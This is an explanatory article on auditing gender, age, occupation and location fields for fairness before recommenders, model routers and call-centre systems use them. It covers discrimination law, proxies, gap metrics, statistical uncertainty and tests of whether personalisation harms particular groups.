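# Auditing gender, age, occupation and location for fairness before AI systems route users by them

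## Profile fields, routing decisions and what an audit asks

A fairness audit checks whether an AI system serves some groups of people worse than others. This matters especially when a service sorts its users before serving them. A film site, a chatbot, a bank's telephone line or a public employment office may store each user's gender, age, occupation and location. Each of these entries is a *profile field*, whether the user declared it or the service inferred it. Software may use these fields to make a *routing decision*, an automated choice about what the person sees, which AI model answers or how long the wait will be. Auditors carry out a *pre-use audit* before the service lets a field influence live decisions, when the field is still easy to leave out.

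### Recommenders and routers

A *recommender* ranks the items in a catalogue for a particular user and shows the top of the list. On a film site, for instance, it compares a user's ratings with other people's and suggests films that viewers with similar tastes enjoyed. Some newer recommenders pass the user's history to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to *Stairway to Fairness* (2025), a comparison of fairness measures for recommenders, these models easily handle fine detail such as what a jobseeker studied, but putting sensitive attributes in the prompt can change the quality and fairness of the results.

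A *router* picks which system will handle a request. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes it from a cascade. A router looks at the request and chooses once from a pool of models, while a cascade tries a small, fast model first and moves up to a larger one only if the first answer seems too poor. Both exist mainly to save money, since easy questions don't need a strong model.

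Many people first used a router in August 2025, when OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any stated wish, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached the usage limit, smaller versions took over. The pool included both weaker, cheaper models and stronger, more expensive ones (Fortune, 2025), so the choice could affect the quality of the answer.

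OpenAI withdrew that router from free users and $5 subscribers in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A year later, the models available in an ordinary chat depend largely on the user's subscription. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model of its family, for free and Go users, while paying users can select stronger ones. Other parts of ChatGPT still choose models automatically. ChatGPT Dots, personal assistants that keep working while the user is away, pick a model for each task and can switch partway through, according to Sood (2026) in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*.

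A system can route users to call-centre queues as well as to models. Call centres have long sorted people this way, and the software is commercially available. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, documents how a call centre can look up a field such as the caller's city and route the call by its value. One AWS tutorial uses the caller's profile to route the call to a queue named after a postcode, 98109. Another AWS example, from 2023, sends repeat callers to a queue with a shorter wait.

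Routing can also determine the level of service a person gets. Since April 2026, companies that use Amazon Connect have been able to order their outgoing calls by up to ten profile attributes, and AWS suggests customer lifetime value, account tier or appointment date. An earlier Smart Customer Service article, *Are Companies Using 'Customer Scores' to Prioritize Callers for Service?*, summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation of companies that let more valuable customers reach an agent sooner.

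A system may also route users to a human reviewer, who may confirm or overturn the software's proposal, or to a safety mode, such as the teenage version of ChatGPT. What counts as a worse result depends on the destination. Users in a queue wait longer, users sent to a weaker model get more wrong answers, and adults in a teenage safety mode lose features and some content. Auditors therefore have to define what they are measuring before they can compare groups.

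### How a trait enters the system

The simplest way for a system to get a profile field is for the user to fill it in. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new customization options are exactly what I've been waiting for* (2025) reports that in January 2025 OpenAI added a box to ChatGPT's settings with the question "What do you do?" According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, such instructions apply to all chats, so a nurse who fills in the box once also supplies an occupation to later conversations about tax or holidays.

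A company can also infer a field from behaviour. ChatGPT's age prediction, for example, draws on signals such as topics and hours of use. OpenAI acknowledges that the system can place an account in the teenage version even when the user has given a date of birth. Inference adds a source of error that declaration lacks, because a wrong guess gives a person the treatment meant for another group.

A trait that no field records can still affect decisions through a *proxy*, a variable that stands in for one that is missing or withheld. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loans. The data contain nothing about skin colour, but the model learns that people in one postcode often defaulted, and the bank turns down applicants who live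 there. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the refusals fall on one racial group. The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, on whom the study draws, use the term "redundant encodings" when other data already contain the trait. For example, researchers showed in 2009 that they could predict a Facebook user's sexual orientation from the user's list of friends.

Afiniti, whose software pairs callers with call-centre agents, lists "protected class data" among the data it does not use, and a later version of the page names age there. It does use consumer data that it buys commercially. TechRadar's *This call center AI system will match you* said the software adds census information about the caller's area to each caller's profile, and a trade report in No Jitter included male/female and place of residence among the attributes that could be used in the match. The press accounts are undated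 and may describe earlier versions of the product, so they do not prove the firm's statement wrong. But a neighbourhood's census figures reveal a good deal about its residents' age, income and ethnicity, so an audit would need to examine the pairings as well as the list of excluded fields to find out whether they still follow those traits.

### The same field as input and as label

A profile field can be used as an *input* or as an *audit label*. An input goes into the software and can change the decision. An audit label is kept out of the software, and an auditor uses it afterwards to group users and compare how they fared.

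The way an auditor groups users limits what a fairness comparison can reveal. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) compares users of a well-known film-rating dataset by gender, by three age bands and by occupation. It puts students, homemakers, retired people and unemployed people in one occupation group and fourteen occupations, from farmer to executive, in the other. If the recommender served executives well and farmers badly, the difference would not show up in this comparison. Missing labels also limit an audit, because users without them may be left out. *Stairway to Fairness* drops film users who did not give their gender, age or occupation, so its results describe only people who gave all three.

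Companies often respond to worries about discrimination by deleting the sensitive field from the input, but this does not guarantee equal results. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that parts of the US justice system use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Race is not an input to COMPAS, as Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts, but in 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared its results by race. The program was right in 61 percent of cases, but among people who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the program, disputed that this made it unfair, and the two sides mainly disagreed about which standard of fairness to apply. The comparison required data on defendants' race, even though the program itself did not use it.

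Deleting a trait from the inputs removes one way it can affect a decision but leaves the proxies in place. If the company also deletes the label, it can no longer detect any remaining gap. Deleting the proxies too rarely solves the problem cleanly, because a variable that correlates with ethnicity may also be relevant to the decision. Barocas and Selbst concluded that protecting disadvantaged groups in such cases somewhat reduces accuracy for everybody.

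Privacy is a fair objection to keeping gender or ethnicity on file for audits. Someone could steal or misuse the data, and European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more than they need for a given purpose. The law's principle of purpose limitation partly answers this objection. A company that collects data for one stated purpose should not use it for unrelated ones, which is a reason to keep the audit label away from the software that makes the decisions.

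### Direct and indirect discrimination

A *protected characteristic* is a trait for which discrimination law restricts treating people differently. The list varies by country and sector. According to EU Monitor's summary, the European Union's treaties provide a basis for action against discrimination by sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Gender and age are therefore covered in principle, but occupation and location are not listed. The European Convention on Human Rights has a more open list, which ends with "other status".

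*Direct discrimination* means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A simple example is a call centre that puts women in a slower queue because their gender field is set to "female".

*Indirect discrimination*, which American lawyers call *disparate impact*, occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) defines it this way for racial and ethnic origin, and other EU directives largely share the definition. Indirect discrimination does not require intent. To justify the practice, an organisation needs a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary.

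Occupation and location matter under this definition because a rule about either can burden a group that the law does protect. Princeton Review, an American tutoring company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online service, depending on where the customer lived. According to the ProPublica analysis that Zuiderveen Borgesius cites, customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to see the higher prices, regardless of income. The company probably did not intend this and may simply have found that customers in some areas would pay more.

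Cases of this kind are hard for the people affected to discover. An applicant turned down by a bank's website sees only that refusal and cannot tell whether the site refuses women more often than men. Claimants often rely on statistics to show the disadvantage, and the organisation that runs the system is usually best placed to produce them.

Some unequal treatment falls outside these categories. If a company ranks callers by how much they spend, and spending doesn't correlate with any protected characteristic, most discrimination statutes don't apply. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that such sorting can still be unfair, for instance when it reinforces social inequality. An auditor who checks only legally protected traits will miss this kind of unfairness.

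### Three questions before a field goes live

A pre-use audit has to answer three separate questions, and a good answer to one does not carry over to the others.

**Does the system already serve groups unequally?** This question concerns the system before anyone adds the field. Moslem and Kelleher warn that a router built to save money will give its worst answers to the requests that small models handle badly. If those requests come disproportionately from speakers of under-represented languages or people with non-standard writing styles, the router creates an unintended gap between groups. Overall accuracy can hide this gap. If a service answers 90 percent of requests correctly for a group of 900 users and 60 percent for a group of 100, with one request from each user, its overall rate is 87 percent. If a new router raises the large group's rate to 92 percent and lowers the small group's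 to 50 percent, the overall rate still rises to 87.8 percent.

An audit should report results for each user group and how often each group's requests go to the weaker model. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of model routing, makes both checks by task type rather than by user group. A router could pass both checks on every task type and still serve older users worse, so a fairness audit needs data labelled by user group.

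To find out whether adding a field helps or harms each group, the auditor compares the system with and without it, group by group. In the postcode queue, for example, some callers may gain from an agent who works near their address and knows the area. But where the local queue has two agents and a long line, callers would have done better in the general queue, and the average over all callers could still look good.

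**Is using the field lawful and justified, even if it helps?** Improving accuracy does not by itself make a field lawful or justified. A gender field might improve service for both women and men and still send a woman to a worse queue than a man in the same situation, which is the comparison used to assess direct discrimination. Austria had a public dispute of this kind over a plan to score jobseekers with a model that used gender as an input. Disputes over location or occupation are more often about whether the field is necessary, or whether the company could achieve the same aim in a less burdensome way, such as by asking callers what they need. If it could, the case for using the field is weak, however well the field performs.

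## How a performance gap between groups is calculated

To find out whether a system already serves groups unequally, an auditor scores the result for each user, averages the scores within each group and compares the averages. The choice of score, how the auditor defines the groups and the number of users in each can all change the gap between the averages.

### Scoring a list of recommendations

Researchers usually test a recommender on old records. They hide the latest part of each user's history and check whether the software suggests the items the user went on to choose, which count as *relevant*. *Recall* is the share of relevant items that appear among the first k suggestions:

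Recall@k = relevant items in the top k ÷ all relevant items

If a user went on to watch four films and the top ten included three of them, recall@10 is 75 percent. Recall ignores the order of the list, although people look mostly at the top. *NDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) takes order into account. In the version that *Informed Dataset Selection* (2025) gives, each item adds its relevance, divided by a number that grows with its position:

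DCG@k = rel₁/log₂(2) + rel₂/log₂(3) + … + relₖ/log₂(k+1)

NDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ the DCG@k of the best possible order

In the simplest case, rel is 1 for a relevant item and 0 for any other. Suppose a user has two relevant films and sees a list of five. If the relevant films are first and fourth, DCG is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best order would put them first and second, giving a DCG of 1.63, so NDCG is 1.43 / 1.63 = 0.88. If they are fourth and fifth, NDCG drops to 0.50. Recall is 100 percent in both cases because the list includes both relevant films.

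Some researchers use a steeper formula. *How Does Topology Bias Distort Message Passing?* (2024) replaces rel with 2^rel − 1. The two versions give the same result when relevance is yes or no (1 or 0). With star ratings, a five-star film counts for 31 in the steeper version and 5 in the other. Auditors should state which version they use.

Old records are also incomplete. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* points out that evaluators usually treat an item without a rating as irrelevant, which makes a recommender look worse than it is. If older users rate fewer films than younger ones, part of the performance gap between them may come from the missing ratings.

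### Comparing group averages

With two groups, the performance gap is one group's average score minus the other's. With more groups, auditors often report the *range*, which is the highest group average minus the lowest. They can also report the score of the worst-off group. *Stairway to Fairness* instead averages the scores of the worst-off quarter of the groups, so that a single unusual group affects the result less.

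A third option is the mean absolute difference. *Fairness*, a documentation page for the recommender software WarpRec, defines it as the average gap in NDCG over all pairs of groups. The formula printed in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* divides by twice the number of pairs, so with two groups it gives half the gap. Mean absolute differences from different sources may therefore not be comparable.

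These measures can rank systems differently. Suppose one recommender scores 0.50 for group A and 0.40 for group B, while another scores 0.30 and 0.29. The second has the smaller range, but both groups would be better off with the first.

The same conflict appears in real data. *Stairway to Fairness* tested four language models as music recommenders, with and without the user's profile in the prompt, and compared 29 groups defined by gender, age and continent. Qwen2.5 with the profile had the smallest range, 0.331, but also the lowest score for the worst-off quarter of groups, 0.043. GLM-4 with the profile had a range of 0.604 and a worst-off score of 0.273. An auditor who looked only at the range would have chosen Qwen2.5, even though GLM-4 served the worst-off groups better.

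Differences and ratios can conflict too. If a system is right for 98 percent of one group and 96 percent of another, the success rates differ by two points and their ratio is 0.98, but the second group gets errors twice as often. Ratios, such as the impact ratio in hiring audits, also become unstable when favourable outcomes are rare. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) applied two disparity measures to the same answers. One stayed near zero for every model, while the other often had no finite value because some groups had almost no favourable outcomes.

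Other measures give different results because they are based on different ideas of fairness. Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues, in *A Flexible Framework for Evaluating User and Item Fairness in Recommender Systems*, argue that fairness need not mean equal results. A shop may want to serve paying members better than free users, for example, so their measure lets the designer set the target. The choice of target can affect the score more than the data does. One measure in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0, or perfectly fair, when each group's share of the results matches its share of the users. If a group of 9,000 users and a group of 1,000 get the same average NDCG, this measure gives 0.74. For most audits of profile fields, equal service is the more natural target, and the range and the worst-off score are easier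 to explain.

### Routing rates and results after routing

For a router that chooses between one strong and one weak model, the two basic formulas are:

Routing rate = a group's requests sent to the strong model ÷ all the group's requests

Accuracy after routing = routing rate × strong model's accuracy + (1 − routing rate) × weak model's accuracy

In the table's invented example, both models are less accurate for group B, and the router sends group B to the strong model less often.

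| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Weak model's accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Routing rate to the strong model | 60% | 30% |
| Accuracy after routing | 82% | 66% |
| Accuracy if the routing rate were 60% | 82% | 72% |

The gap is 16 points. If the router sent group B to the strong model as often as it sends group A, B's accuracy would rise from 66 to 72 percent. So 6 of the 16 points come from routing, and the other 10 come from the models. The company can close the 6-point part by changing the router, but closing the rest requires models that are more accurate for group B.

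None of this is visible in the overall figure. With 9,000 users in A and 1,000 in B, and one question from each, overall accuracy is 80.4 percent, close to A's result. The router makes 5,700 calls to the strong model. If it spread those calls evenly, both groups would have a routing rate of 57 percent. A's accuracy would drop slightly to 81.4 percent, B's would rise to 71.4 percent, and overall accuracy would still be 80.4 percent. In this example, the company could remove the routing part of the gap at no extra cost.

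The split is this simple only because the strong model adds 20 points for both groups. If it answered only 70 percent of B's questions correctly, B's accuracy would be 63 percent and the gap would be 19 points. Raising B to A's routing rate would close 3 of those points, while lowering A to B's rate would close 6. Both answers are correct, so an auditor should report both. The first is more useful to a company that plans to improve B's service.

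The formula also assumes that the questions sent to each model are typical of the group. But routers are designed to send hard questions to the strong model, which can make that model look worse in the service's logs than it is. To avoid this, the auditor can run both models on the same sample of questions from each group and calculate the results each routing rule would have produced.

With both models' answers, an auditor can also compare the router with an *oracle*, a hypothetical router that knows in advance which model will do best. For each group, the oracle's accuracy minus the real router's is the accuracy lost through imperfect choices. Two groups can have the same accuracy but very different losses. If the router gets 70 percent for both groups, but the oracle could reach 75 percent for A and 90 percent for B, then A loses 5 percentage points and B loses 20.

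No real router comes close to the oracle, which has the answers before it chooses. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* tested eight fairly small models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The best single model got 60.7 percent right, while at least one of the eight was right on 91.3 percent. Across four such tests, the best practical router recovered only 7.5 to 14.4 percent of the difference between the best single model and the oracle. A large loss is therefore normal, but an auditor should worry if the loss is much larger for one group than for another.

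Random routing with the same budget is a useful baseline for the low end. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) found that RouteLLM, a router trained on people's preferences between answers, scored 1.30 points below random routing. The requests it rated as most in need of the strong model weren't the ones that benefited most from that model. With such a router, a group whose requests go to the strong model more often benefits less than the higher rate suggests.

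The same calculation works for gaps in waiting time or cost. Speakers of under-represented languages, a group Moslem and Kelleher worry about, could face higher routing costs as well as worse answers.

### Errors at the decision threshold

Many systems turn a score into a yes-or-no decision. A service might estimate a user's age and switch on a teenage safety mode if the estimate is below 18. The average error of the estimates is a poor measure of how many users are put in the wrong mode.

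Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, give a striking example. They tested software that estimates age from the photographs in Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, to help staff spot false dates of birth. On 283,515 test images, the average error was 2.94 years, which sounds good. But the software put 21.4 percent of people aged 60 or over below 60, the age at which people qualify for some pensions and benefits. Such an error is a *false rejection*:

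False rejection rate = eligible people whom the system places on the wrong side of the threshold ÷ all eligible people

At 18, the software wrongly placed only 2.4 percent of adults below the threshold. It does worse at 60, partly because it underestimates the age of people 60 and over by an average of 2.2 years, which places many people in their early sixties below the threshold. The opposite error, a *false acceptance*, was much rarer at 60, with 2.6 percent of younger people placed at 60 or above.

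With a margin around the threshold, the software rejects only people it estimates to be more than 2.7 years below 60 and leaves unclear cases to a document check. This reduces false rejections to 11.0 percent, partly because the unclear cases no longer count as errors. An auditor should therefore also report how many people in each group have to go through the document check. The researchers chose this margin using the test images themselves, so it may work less well on new ones.

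The average error was 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women. Athar and colleagues recommend judging fairness by comparing false rejections and manual reviews between groups, rather than by that small difference, because those outcomes are what affect people. This is sound advice for any system with a threshold. Their results depend on declared dates of birth, which the software is meant to check. The test set included only 42 images of 26 transgender people, which was too few to report on.

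### Age bins, combined groups and missing answers

To compare users by age, an auditor usually sorts them into age groups, and the boundaries affect the result. Athar and colleagues found that, on a public set of celebrity photographs, their software underestimated the ages of people aged 50 to 62 by 4.9 years on average, and those of people aged 60 and over by 8.8 years.

*Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) warns that poorly chosen bins can magnify bias in later analysis. It proposes boundaries that keep the mix of groups the same, or nearly the same, in every bin. A simpler precaution is to choose the bins before looking at the results, then repeat the analysis with a second set of bins. If the service treats people differently once they reach a certain age, one boundary should fall at that age.

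Comparing groups by one field at a time can hide a gap. For example, a system might be right for 90 percent of younger women and older men but only 70 percent of older women and younger men. If the four groups are equally large, the average is 80 percent for women, men, younger users and older users. The gap appears only in *intersectional groups*, which combine two or more fields.

Combining attributes creates a problem because the groups shrink quickly. The film data in *Stairway to Fairness* had 620 test users in 12 groups by gender, age and occupation. There were 279 working men aged 25 to 49 but only two non-working women aged 50 or over. The job data had 36 groups with a median size of seven. Even the music data, with 16,611 users, included groups of one.

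Tiny groups can determine the range. For one model on the music data, the range was 1.000, the largest possible, meaning that one group had a perfect average and another scored zero. Such extreme averages are unlikely in a group of thousands but can easily occur when a group has only one member. Auditors can set a minimum group size, but they should then list the groups they left out, since a group too small to measure may still be badly served.

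An auditor can keep users who left a field blank as a separate group instead of dropping them. This is the better default because it shows whether those users get worse results. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of fairness corrections for early warning systems, kept people of unknown gender as a separate group, although the test set had only 42 of them.

Scoring users who don't state their gender as a separate group lets an auditor work out how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose a system is right for 85 percent of 400 users who say they are women, 85 percent of 400 who say they are men, and 70 percent of 200 who don't say. Among those who answered, there is no gap. If all 200 who didn't say were women, the true figure for women would be 80 percent, five points below the men's. If all 200 were men, the men would be five points behind. Assuming the system is equally accurate for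 the women and men who didn't answer, the auditor can say only that the gap lies between those extremes. Guessing the missing genders from names would narrow the range but add errors.

### How certain the gap is

An audit normally covers a sample of users, and another sample would give a slightly different gap. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. Auditors usually report a 95 percent interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true gap in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For two large groups with one question per user, it is approximately:

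gap ± 1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m )

Here a and b are the two groups' accuracies, and n and m are their numbers of users. In the routing example, with 9,000 and 1,000 users, the gap is 16 points and the interval runs from about 13 to 19. With a tenth as many users in each group, it would run from about 6 to 26. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so adding users to the larger one would barely narrow the interval.

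For measures without a simple formula, such as NDCG, auditors often use the *bootstrap*. They sample users from each group with replacement, so some users appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the gap, repeat this many times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the confidence interval. *One Size Fits None* (2025), a study of medical AI, used 1,000 such samples to compare patient groups, and *Fairness Theatre* used 5,000. If each user asked several questions, the auditor should sample users rather than individual questions, because one person's questions tend to resemble each other.

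*Fairness Theatre* used the same fitted methods in every sample, so its intervals reflect which people were in the test set, but not how the results might change with retraining. An auditor who expects frequent retraining also needs to test several trained versions.

The bootstrap can fail in small groups. If a system is right for all eight members of a group, every new sample will also be 100 percent right, and the interval will have zero width. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends a Bayesian interval when any of the counts is in single digits. This method first assumes that every success rate is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the data. For the group of eight, it gives a plausible range of about 66 to almost 100 percent, which much better reflects the uncertainty in a sample that small.

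Intervals also give more consistent results than a fixed limit on the gap. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, split the COMPAS data into training and test sets in 20 random ways. For one small group, a limit of ten percentage points signalled unfairness in roughly half the splits, while their interval-based test never did. In a large group from census data, the test detected a gap that was too small to exceed the fixed limit. However, failing to detect a gap does not prove equal treatment, especially in a small group.

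The range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest group scores, needs particular care because chance alone can make it large. If a system is equally accurate, at 80 percent, for 12 groups of 30 users each, the range in measured accuracy will average roughly 24 points. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites research showing that sampling variation can inflate summaries of disparity in this way. Correcting the estimate for this inflation doesn't necessarily make its bootstrap interval reliable.

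Making many comparisons also raises the chance of finding a gap where none exists. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compared the career advice that language models gave to eight identity groups. Eight groups form 28 pairs, and the study used four measures, such as sentiment and politeness, which makes 112 comparisons for each model. At the usual 5 percent significance level, five or six of them would look significant on average even if the model treated all the groups the same. The 36 groups in the job data would form 630 pairs.

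The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. With 28 pairs, a gap counts only if chance alone would produce one that large or larger less than 0.18 percent of the time. The correction also widens the intervals. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* used it to account for picking the best of eight models on the test data. On one set of science questions, the interval for the oracle's advantage widened from 6.6–13.6 points to 1.6–18.1 points.

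A less strict approach is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the auditor reports. The choice depends on whether the audit is meant to certify a system or flag possible problems. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* cites this distinction from the statisticians Cherian and Candès. A company that wants to certify that no group has a gap above a certain size needs intervals that hold for all groups at once. If it is only flagging groups to investigate further, it can accept a few false alarms.

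Measuring a gap well is not enough to decide whether to act on it. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) simulated audits in which they knew whether a gap was real and large enough to act on. A rule based on the observed gap alone raised false alarms in 37 percent of the cases that needed no action and missed 16 percent of the cases that needed action. Using only the confidence interval reduced false alarms to 23 percent but missed 45 percent of the cases that needed action. A rule that combined the gap, its uncertainty and the size of the group reduced both error rates to below 5 percent.

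Fan and Wang then applied their rule to 38 audits of standard datasets. Based on the gap alone, 32 needed correction. Under the combined rule, only eight needed immediate correction and 20 needed more data. Collecting more data is often practical in a pre-use audit because the company can keep the field switched off in the meantime. But the rule was too slow to act in simulations where real bias was very rare, and Fan and Wang suggest that precautionary measures may be better when waiting for proof would do serious harm.

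## Testing whether a profile field helps every group

Before adding a profile field, an auditor has to compare how well the system serves each group with and without the field, in addition to measuring the performance gap between groups. The gap alone doesn't show whether the field helps every group. A field might narrow the gap between women and men by making the service worse for men, or widen it while making the service better for both.

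### The fair use conditions

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turned the comparison with and without a field into a formal test. The developer trains two models on the same data, a *generic model* without the field and a *personalised model* with it. The auditor runs both on people outside the training data and works out R, the share of wrong predictions, for each group. Here h₀ is the generic model and h_g is the personalised model when it receives a person's true group, g. Every group must then meet two *fair use conditions*:

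R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0

R_g(h_g′) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0

The upper condition, *rationality*, means that the group gets no more errors from the personalised model than from the generic one. The lower condition, *envy-freeness*, means that the group would do no better if the model treated its members as another group, g′. To check envy-freeness, the auditor changes the field in each person's record, keeps everything else the same and runs the model again. If women over 60 get better predictions when their records list them as male, the model is using gender badly for them.

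An auditor testing six groups makes six comparisons with the generic model and 30 between groups, so they need to correct for multiple comparisons.

For a router, R could be the share of requests answered wrongly after routing, or a measure other than error, such as the average wait. It should measure what users get, which may differ from what training optimised. The conditions assume that people want accuracy. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but a loan applicant may prefer an approval to a correct prediction.

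Envy-freeness is harder to check in a recommender, because old records don't show how a user would have reacted to someone else's list. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021) proposes a live experiment that sometimes shows a user an item chosen by another user's recommendation policy. The auditor can then compare the user's reactions to those items with their reactions to their own recommendations. This requires access to the running system, and the auditor must first check that one person's recommendations don't reveal private information to another.

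The conditions also affect consent. If a model meets both, people get the best expected accuracy by stating their group truthfully. If it fails either one, a well-informed member of the harmed group would leave the field blank or lie. Suriyakumar and colleagues call such a model coercive when people must supply the data. This matters most for fields that users fill in themselves, such as occupation, and for sensitive ones such as HIV status.

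Passing the test doesn't amount to consent, however. A user may reasonably decide that a gain of half a percentage point isn't worth the loss of privacy.

### Sleep apnoea: a small gain overall and losses for two groups

Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate the problem using a model that screens patients for obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They trained the model with and without age group and sex as inputs. The last column below shows the change in each group's error rate as an approximate number of people.

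| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | −5 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | +1 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | −4 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | −1 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | +3 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | −5 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | −11 |

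Adding age and sex reduced the overall error rate by one percentage point but raised the rate for women over 60 and men under 30. An audit of one field at a time would have missed both increases, because the table implies that error fell for women as a whole, for men as a whole and for each of the three age groups.

But the increase for women over 60 amounts to about three people. To judge whether this could be chance, an auditor can use McNemar's test, which uses only the people whom one model gets right and the other gets wrong. In the clearest case, three women went from a right prediction to a wrong one and none went the other way. If each change were equally likely to go either way, there would be a one in eight chance that all three were for the worse. If ten women had lost a correct prediction and seven had gained one, the net loss would still be three, but chance would produce a loss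 at least that large 31 percent of the time. Neither result would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The table's figures are also training errors, measured on the patients used to build the models. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the effects also appear in test data. In their wider study, which rebalanced the data and tested on separate patients, a similar apnoea model did worse than this table suggests. Adding age and sex raised the overall error by 1.0 point and the worst-affected group's error by 9.6 points, and no group's error fell. However, a test set of a fifth of the 1,152 patients would have only about 230 people, with around ten in each of the two youngest groups before rebalancing. The example is a good illustration of why averages mislead, but it is weak evidence that adding age and sex harms these particular groups.

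### How a useful field can harm a group

It may seem odd that extra information could make predictions worse, since the model could simply ignore it. But training normally minimises the total number of errors, and a model can reduce the total by sacrificing a small group. An invented example by Suriyakumar and colleagues shows how this happens. Everyone in a group has the same correct answer:

| Group | Correct answer | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
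|---|---|---|---|
| 24 young women | No | 0 | 24 |
| 25 young men | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| 25 older women | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| 27 older men | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 50 | 24 |

The generic model can't distinguish between these people, so it gives everyone the most common answer, "no", and is wrong for 50. The personalised model adds points to a person's score for being young and for being female. Being young has to add enough points to change a man's answer to "yes", and being female has to do the same for an older person. Young women get both sets of points, so the model answers "yes" for all 24 of them, which is wrong. If they claimed to be older men, the model would correctly answer "no" for all of them.

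The model goes wrong because it lacks an *interaction term*, a separate weight for the combination of young and female. Without one, it can't get all four groups right, and it makes the fewest errors by getting the 24 young women wrong.

A similar problem arises when another input means different things for different groups. Suppose long messages signal a hard question when they come from engineers but not when they come from teachers. A simple router that adds occupation as one more input can raise or lower every teacher's score by the same amount, but it can't give message length a different weight for teachers.

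Training on a small sample can also make predictions worse for a group. In another of the paper's examples, a group has 125 people in the training data, and the correct answer is "no" for 65 of them. The personalised model switches its prediction for the whole group from "yes" to "no", which reduces errors on the training data by five. But in the full population, "yes" is correct for 130 out of every 250 members, so the switch adds ten errors per 250 people. A change in the user population after launch can also make personalisation harmful to a group, which is a reason to repeat the test.

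### The clinical study and the remedies

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained models on six medical datasets, mostly from intensive care, to find out how common such losses are. For each dataset they combined three types of model with three ways of including the group fields, and tested the resulting models on a fifth of the patients. With the standard approach, a logistic regression with a separate input for each field, at least one group was significantly worse off in error rate on four of the six datasets. The same was true on five of the six for two other measures, how well the model ranked patients by risk and how reliable its risk estimates were.

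The study used a 10 percent significance level, which is lenient. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, six independent tests of a field with no effect would produce at least one false positive 47 percent of the time. The study is good evidence that developers should check for harm, but it doesn't show how often a chatbot's router or a call centre would fail the same test.

Every modelling technique caused harm in at least one case. In one dataset of patients with cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart can't pump enough blood, the standard model harmed older men. Giving each combination of age and sex its own input solved that problem but harmed older women.

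In a second case, researchers added sex and race to a model that predicted deaths among 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury. The overall error rate fell by 1.4 points, but it rose by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. The error rate for men in the "other" category would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any race category but that one.

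The simplest remedy is to give the harmed groups the generic model. This restores the accuracy they would have had without the fields, and the other groups keep their gains. Removing sex and race for everyone would also have protected Black men, but white men would have lost their 8.1-point improvement.

This remedy has two drawbacks. It restores rationality but doesn't guarantee envy-freeness, since a group might do better with the predictions meant for another group. The service also has to know who belongs to the harmed group to give them the generic model, so it still uses the field to treat people differently, which may be unlawful for some characteristics.

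Another option is to train a separate model for each group. In the kidney data, this cut the error rate by 15.6 points for Black men and 33.1 points for Black women. But a separate model is trained on data from fewer people, so it can do worse than a shared one. For white men, it cut the error rate by only 3.7 points, less than half the reduction they got from the shared personalised model.

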